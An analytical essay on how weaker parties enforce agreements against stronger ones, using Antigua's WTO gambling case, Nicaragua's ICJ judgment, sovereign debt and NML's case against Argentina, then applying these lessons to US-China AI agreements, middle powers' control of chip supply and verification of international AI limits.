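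Some evidence on how enforcement affects cooperation comes from studies of contracts between individuals. In one well-known experiment, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had some participants act as employers and others as workers. When employers could fine workers whom they caught shirking, voluntary cooperation fell so much that the two sides together earned less than without fines. The employers still preferred the contracts with fines, because they took a larger share of the smaller total.

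Suppose a state would gain 10 from breaching an agreement but lose 12 in goodwill, so it keeps its word. The parties then add a penalty of 4, and other governments come to see paying it as an acceptable way out. If the loss of goodwill falls to 5 as a result, the state would lose only 9 in total, so it breaches the agreement. In this example, a small penalty deters the state less than no penalty would, but a penalty above 5 would deter it again.

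It is uncertain how far these results apply to states. Scott and Stephan acknowledge that states and individuals make decisions differently, but think they are similar enough for the comparison to be useful. A worker who resents a fine may put in less effort, but several of the governments that carry out a treaty may have had no part in negotiating it. Crowding out also matters less when there is little voluntary cooperation to lose. Weak parties usually face this problem, because the stronger party would barely notice their withdrawal.

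A weaker party may have more to fear from the stronger one leaving the agreement altogether. The United States responded this way to rulings against it in its disputes with Antigua and Nicaragua.

### Antigua's gambling case

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state of about 100,000 people, had developed an internet gambling industry that served American customers. The United States prosecuted foreign operators, and in 2003 Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles disputes about trade agreements, arguing that the United States had promised to open its market to these services.

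The WTO's Appellate Body agreed in 2005 that the promise existed. It accepted that the United States could ban remote gambling to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied the ban equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. The United States had until April 2006 to comply, and in 2007 a second panel found that it had not done so.

Antigua then asked to impose $3.443 billion a year in retaliation. In the WTO's *United States* (2007), the arbitrators allowed $21 million, about 0.6% of that. Antigua had calculated its losses as if the United States would have to open its whole market for remote gambling. A majority of the arbitrators assumed that the United States could comply by opening only the market for betting on horse races.

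Under WTO rules, retaliation is meant to make a state comply but may not exceed the yearly harm from the breach. The deterrence condition for companies instead bases the penalty on the gain from a breach, multiplied to allow for the chance of escaping a penalty. The WTO rule limits escalation between large economies, but it allows a small country only a small sanction against the United States, because the harm the country suffers is small relative to the American economy.

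Antigua also had to decide what to withdraw. The rules required it to look first at the sector where the breach occurred, then at other services, and only then at other agreements.

| Form of retaliation | Effect on Antigua | Effect on the United States | What the arbitrators decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting American recreational services | Fewer choices for residents | Almost none, since records showed no such trade | Antigua could reasonably reject it |
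| Restricting transport, insurance and other services | Higher prices and possible harm to tourism | Too small to notice | Possible in principle, but Antigua could reasonably consider it ineffective |
| Tariffs on American goods | Higher prices for an island dependent on imports | Very small, according to Antigua | No decision, because they considered only services |
| Suspending American intellectual property rights | Cost of running the scheme | Loss of royalties for film, music and software companies | Permitted |

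American companies sold Antigua about $100 million of services a year, enough to cover an annual sanction of $21 million. But Antiguans would have borne most of the sanction's cost.

Tariffs on goods would have had the same drawback. If they made Antiguans replace $100 million of American goods with others costing 10% more, Antiguans would pay an extra $10 million, and American companies with a 10% profit margin would lose the same amount in profit. That is nearly 1% of Antigua's yearly income, but the American economy was more than ten thousand times larger, so the loss would be too small to show up in American statistics.

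ASIL's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* explains that intellectual property looked more promising because American companies earn a great deal from it and Antigua could stop paying for it without raising prices at home. Wohl, an analyst at the US International Trade Commission, wrote that such a remedy may give small countries more leverage but can be difficult and costly to manage. To use up $21 million at home each year, each resident would have had to consume about $210 of unlicensed American works. Selling copies abroad would have raised more, but the copies would usually have been illegal in the buyers' countries.

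The WTO formally authorised the suspension in January 2013. Antigua insisted that using it would not be piracy (IP-Watch, 2013), while an American trade official warned that it would discourage foreign investment. Antigua had still not used the right in 2014 (IP-Watch, 2014).

The United States had meanwhile announced in May 2007 that it was removing gambling from its WTO obligations, which meant offering other concessions in return. By that December it had reached terms with larger partners, including the European Union, and the US Trade Representative (USTR) listed Antigua among the remaining claimants. Antigua therefore lost potential allies before it had permission to retaliate.

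By September 2017 Antigua put its losses at more than $200 million. IP-Watch (2017) reports that Antigua had rejected an American offer of about $2 million the year before. According to the Jamaica Observer (2025), the estimate reached $315 million in 2018, more than a quarter of the country's annual output. This equals $21 million a year for 15 years. The United States was still refusing to pay in August 2026, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming*.

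Antigua also depends on the United States in ways unrelated to gambling. In autumn 2026 it planned to support a UN resolution against the American embargo on Cuba. Prime Minister Gaston Browne said his government changed its position after the US State Department warned that a vote for Cuba would endanger talks on visas for Antiguans, according to Radio Télévision Caraibes' *Antigua-et-Barbuda modifie son vote à l'ONU sur Cuba*. Antigua gave way over a symbolic vote, so it has good reason to hesitate before suspending American copyrights.

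Brazil did much better under the same rules. After it won a case against American cotton subsidies, the WTO allowed retaliation worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, partly against intellectual property. Brazil published a list of American goods that would face higher tariffs. In 2010 the United States agreed to pay $147 million a year to support Brazilian cotton growers, and in 2014 it paid another $300 million to end the dispute. The subsidies partly continued, so Brazil got compensation rather than full compliance. Its market was large enough to matter to American exporters, who could put pressure on their own government.

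### Nicaragua's unpaid judgment

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court for disputes between states. Nicaragua objected to American support for the Contras, rebels who were fighting its government, and to the mining of its harbours. The United States denied that the court had jurisdiction. When the judges ruled that it did, the United States withdrew from the case and later ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

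In June 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had used force unlawfully and owed Nicaragua compensation. Two days earlier, the House of Representatives had voted for $100 million in new aid to the Contras, which became law that October. Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, but the United States vetoed the resolution. The General Assembly then supported Nicaragua by 94 votes to 3, but its resolution was not binding. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government that wanted better relations with Washington dropped the claim, and the United States never paid.

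Opponents inside the United States had more influence. The Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12 in April 1984, before the court had issued any ruling, and Congress let military aid to the Contras lapse in 1988. The judgment may have strengthened the opponents' case, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of the scandal over secret funding for the Contras and the peace talks in Central America.

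Stronger states sometimes obey the International Court of Justice. In 2002 it awarded the Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon rather than Nigeria, which had several times Cameroon's population. Nigeria objected at first but handed over the territory in 2008, under an agreement that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had witnessed. Cameroon had states more powerful than Nigeria on its side, whereas Nicaragua's case was against the United States, one of the most powerful states in the world.

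A powerful state's own courts could enforce an agreement that an international court lacks the power to enforce, since the state's officials generally obey them. But domestic courts tend to enforce international agreements only when the parties clearly wanted them to, a tendency Scott and Stephan defend. The US Supreme Court took a similar position in 2008, when it held that an ICJ judgment in favour of Mexican prisoners did not bind Texas without legislation from Congress. A weaker state should therefore ask the stronger one to write the agreement into its domestic law when they sign it.

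### Why a state repays its debts

Lenders to foreign governments face the same problem. A government can refuse to pay, and most of its property is on its own territory. The traditional explanation for repayment is reputation. A state that defaults can't borrow again when its income falls, so it repays to keep that option.

In *Sovereign Debt* (1989), Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff argued that the threat of losing future loans is not enough if the defaulter can still save abroad. Suppose a country alternates between good years, when it earns 120, and bad years, when it earns 80, and interest is 10% a year. The country borrows 20 in each bad year and repays 22 in the next good one. It could instead default in a good year and deposit 18.2 in a foreign bank, which would grow to 20 by the next bad year.

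| | Left to spend in a good year | Left to spend in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Borrows and repays | 120 − 22 = 98 | 80 + 20 = 100 |
| Defaults and saves abroad | 120 − 18.2 = 101.8 | 80 + 20 = 100 |

The defaulter has as much in bad years as before and 3.8 more in good ones, so losing access to loans doesn't hurt it. Bulow and Rogoff prove that this also holds when incomes are uncertain. A state's debt can't grow indefinitely faster than its resources, so at some point its expected payments exceed any new loans it will receive. It can then stop paying, put the money into foreign assets and use them to buy insurance against bad years. Lenders foresee this and refuse to lend unless they have some other sanction, such as seizing assets or disrupting the borrower's trade.

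Several critics have questioned whether the savings are safe or whether the government would save at all. Kenneth Kletzer and Brian Wright pointed out that foreign banks can also break their promises, so a defaulter may not get its deposit back. In the example, if the country expected to lose about 17% of its deposits, it would have to set aside 22 to have 20 left on average, and would do no better than an honest borrower. Manuel Amador argued that a government may be unwilling to save because its rivals could spend the money after the next election, in which case it still needs credit and has a reason to repay.

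Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe argued that a default may damage trust in a government's other dealings, and that savings can't replace this trust. Juan Cruces and Christoph Trebesch studied about 180 debt restructurings and found that governments that imposed larger losses on lenders later paid higher interest and waited longer to borrow again. Governments in deeper trouble may also impose larger losses, so reputation may explain only part of this pattern.

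Both sides of the debate accept that exclusion deters a state only if the state can't replace what it loses. The same was true of Bruges, which could ignore the German merchants as long as it could find other trading partners.

### How NML blocked Argentina's payments

Argentina defaulted on more than $80 billion of bonds in 2001. In 2005 and 2010 it offered new bonds worth far less, and holders of over 90% of the debt accepted. Some investors refused, including NML Capital, a company owned by the American hedge fund Elliott Management. NML won judgments in New York but struggled to collect. In 2012 a court in Ghana detained an Argentine naval training ship at NML's request, but an international tribunal ordered within months that the ship be released.

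NML then used a clause in the old bonds that promised to rank them equally with Argentina's other foreign debt. Thomas Griesa, a federal judge in New York, held that Argentina had broken this promise by paying the new bondholders and refusing to pay the old ones. He ordered Argentina to pay NML and the other plaintiffs in full whenever it paid the new bondholders in full. He also prohibited the banks that handled the payments from helping Argentina evade the order.

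In June 2014 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Argentina's appeal. Argentina sent $539 million to Bank of New York Mellon for the new bondholders, but the bank could not pass it on unless Argentina also paid the plaintiffs more than $1.3 billion. Argentina refused, partly because other investors could have made similar demands, and defaulted again in July. A new government settled in 2016, paying NML and three other funds about $4.65 billion, or 75% of their full claims.

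Griesa had no power over the Argentine treasury, so he used his power over a Manhattan bank that Argentina needed. This let NML make refusing to pay more harmful to Argentina without having to find Argentine assets. The order also harmed bondholders who had already accepted heavy losses and had done nothing wrong. Argentina had accepted New York law when it issued the old bonds, and NML could afford to wait more than a decade. After the case, many governments rewrote the equal-ranking clause in new bonds, so later creditors will find it harder to do the same.

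The method requires a stronger jurisdiction than the debtor's. A court in Antigua could not have stopped payments on American government bonds, because those payments pass through the United States. But a weaker state can look for an intermediary on its own territory, and in AI it might find one in the chip industry.

### The United States and China as rivals

Agreements between the United States and China are closer to agreements between equals, because each country can hurt the other by retaliating. On 16 November 2026, three days before their leaders met in Shenzhen, the United States restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that China's suspension of its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the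 United States was due to expire later that month. Both governments have so far kept a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The United States and China have made less precise promises on AI than on trade. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. Each government published its own wording, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Neither quoted passage defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one, so a government that stayed silent about an incident for a month could deny breaking the agreement.

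On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting he announced another understanding, on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. In the same interview he limited the rule to "major" military actions.

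If a drone chose and attacked a single truck by itself, it would violate a rule about any military decision but perhaps not one about major operations. The word "involved" is vague, since an officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in a minute is involved in some sense. In 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise is narrower, but it leaves less room for argument about what counts as a breach.

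Equal power does not help states enforce an agreement if neither can see what the other is doing. A state can change the software in a weapon without altering anything a satellite could photograph. Limits on large data centres are easier to check because the buildings use a lot of electricity and contain thousands of specialised chips.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that needs no agreement. A state would hold back from trying to dominate others through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack on its data centres. Rivals would have a powerful sanction, but they would still need to know when a project had become dangerous. A mistaken attack could start a war, and a dangerous project might stay hidden until sabotage no longer worked.

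Scott and Stephan's warning may apply to the incident channel. If either government could impose sanctions whenever the other reported losing control of a model, neither would report much. They could agree not to punish incidents reported within a day and to keep sanctions for those that someone else discovers.

### Middle powers and scarce inputs

Most countries can't threaten the United States or China in this way, but some make things that both need. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on mirrors from Germany. Taiwan makes most of those chips, South Korea makes most of the fast memory they use, and Japan supplies many of the chemicals used in chipmaking.

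*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, proposes that middle powers form an agreement without waiting for the superpowers. They would use trade restrictions to discourage dangerous AI development and give the superpowers a reason to join. By contrast, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, proposed in 2025 that the United States and China lead an agreement that limits the size of training runs and keeps AI chips in monitored facilities.

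Suppose a breach is worth 100 to a superpower, and a coalition responds by withholding supplies worth 40 a year until the superpower can replace them. At 5% interest, two years without the supplies would cost the superpower about 74 in today's terms, and three years about 109, so the embargo deters a breach if replacement takes three years but not if it takes two. If the coalition discovers only half of all breaches, the expected loss is halved, and replacement would have to take six years.

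The coalition could still be too slow. Installed chips keep working, so a state can stockpile them before it breaks the agreement. If it expects to build an AI within two years that makes it too powerful for anyone to punish, losses in the third year won't deter it.

| What a coalition could withhold | Countries best placed to do it | How a superpower could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines and repairs | Netherlands, Germany, Japan | Block American parts or develop its own machines |
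| Advanced chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea | Threaten their security or build factories at home |
| Access to customers | European Union and other large markets | Impose tariffs or withdraw its companies' services |
| Sites and power for data centres | Gulf states, Canada, Nordic countries | Stop the supply of chips or build elsewhere |

China and the United States also differ in what suppliers could still withhold from them. Under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld the licence ASML needed to export its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. ASML has never delivered any there, so the Netherlands cannot threaten to stop sending them. China has also had years to look for a substitute, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype. The United States still depends on foreign machines and factories, but its suppliers need American components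 and, in several cases, American military protection.

A larger state can retaliate quickly, as the Netherlands found in its dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of major decisions at the company, which is Chinese-owned but based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. A coalition with shared stockpiles might have held out longer than the Netherlands did alone.

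A superpower can also use supply leverage against middle powers. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A country that wants its own data centres may refuse to join an embargo if the United States can cut off its chips. A superpower could also offer privileges to one member at a time, as Bruges did with the German towns. A coalition would need to compensate the members that lose most. As with the medieval merchants' embargoes, the superpower must also earn enough from the relationship that losing it would hurt.

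### Market access and inspection

A weaker party can more easily use access to its customers as leverage against AI companies than against their governments. The European Union can fine a developer or remove its model from the market without asking the United States to obey a judgment. But a company's government may take its side. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after Donald Trump broke off trade talks over it. The European market is much larger than Canada's, so American companies would lose more by leaving it, and the EU could better withstand a trade dispute.

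Middle powers may have more success if they offer both superpowers a way to check that the other is complying. Neither will trust the other's account of its own data centres, and each will worry that foreign inspectors are spies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six possible layers of checks, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. It cautions that many of these tools have not yet been built or thoroughly tested. Countries that make chips could help develop the security features and make them a condition of sale, before a breach gives the buyer a reason to refuse them.

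In 1986 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania made a similar offer to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The two governments did not take up the plan, but that summer an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences installed earthquake sensors near a Soviet test site. The group had no power to punish anyone, but it helped answer the objection that the Soviet Union would never allow foreign monitoring.
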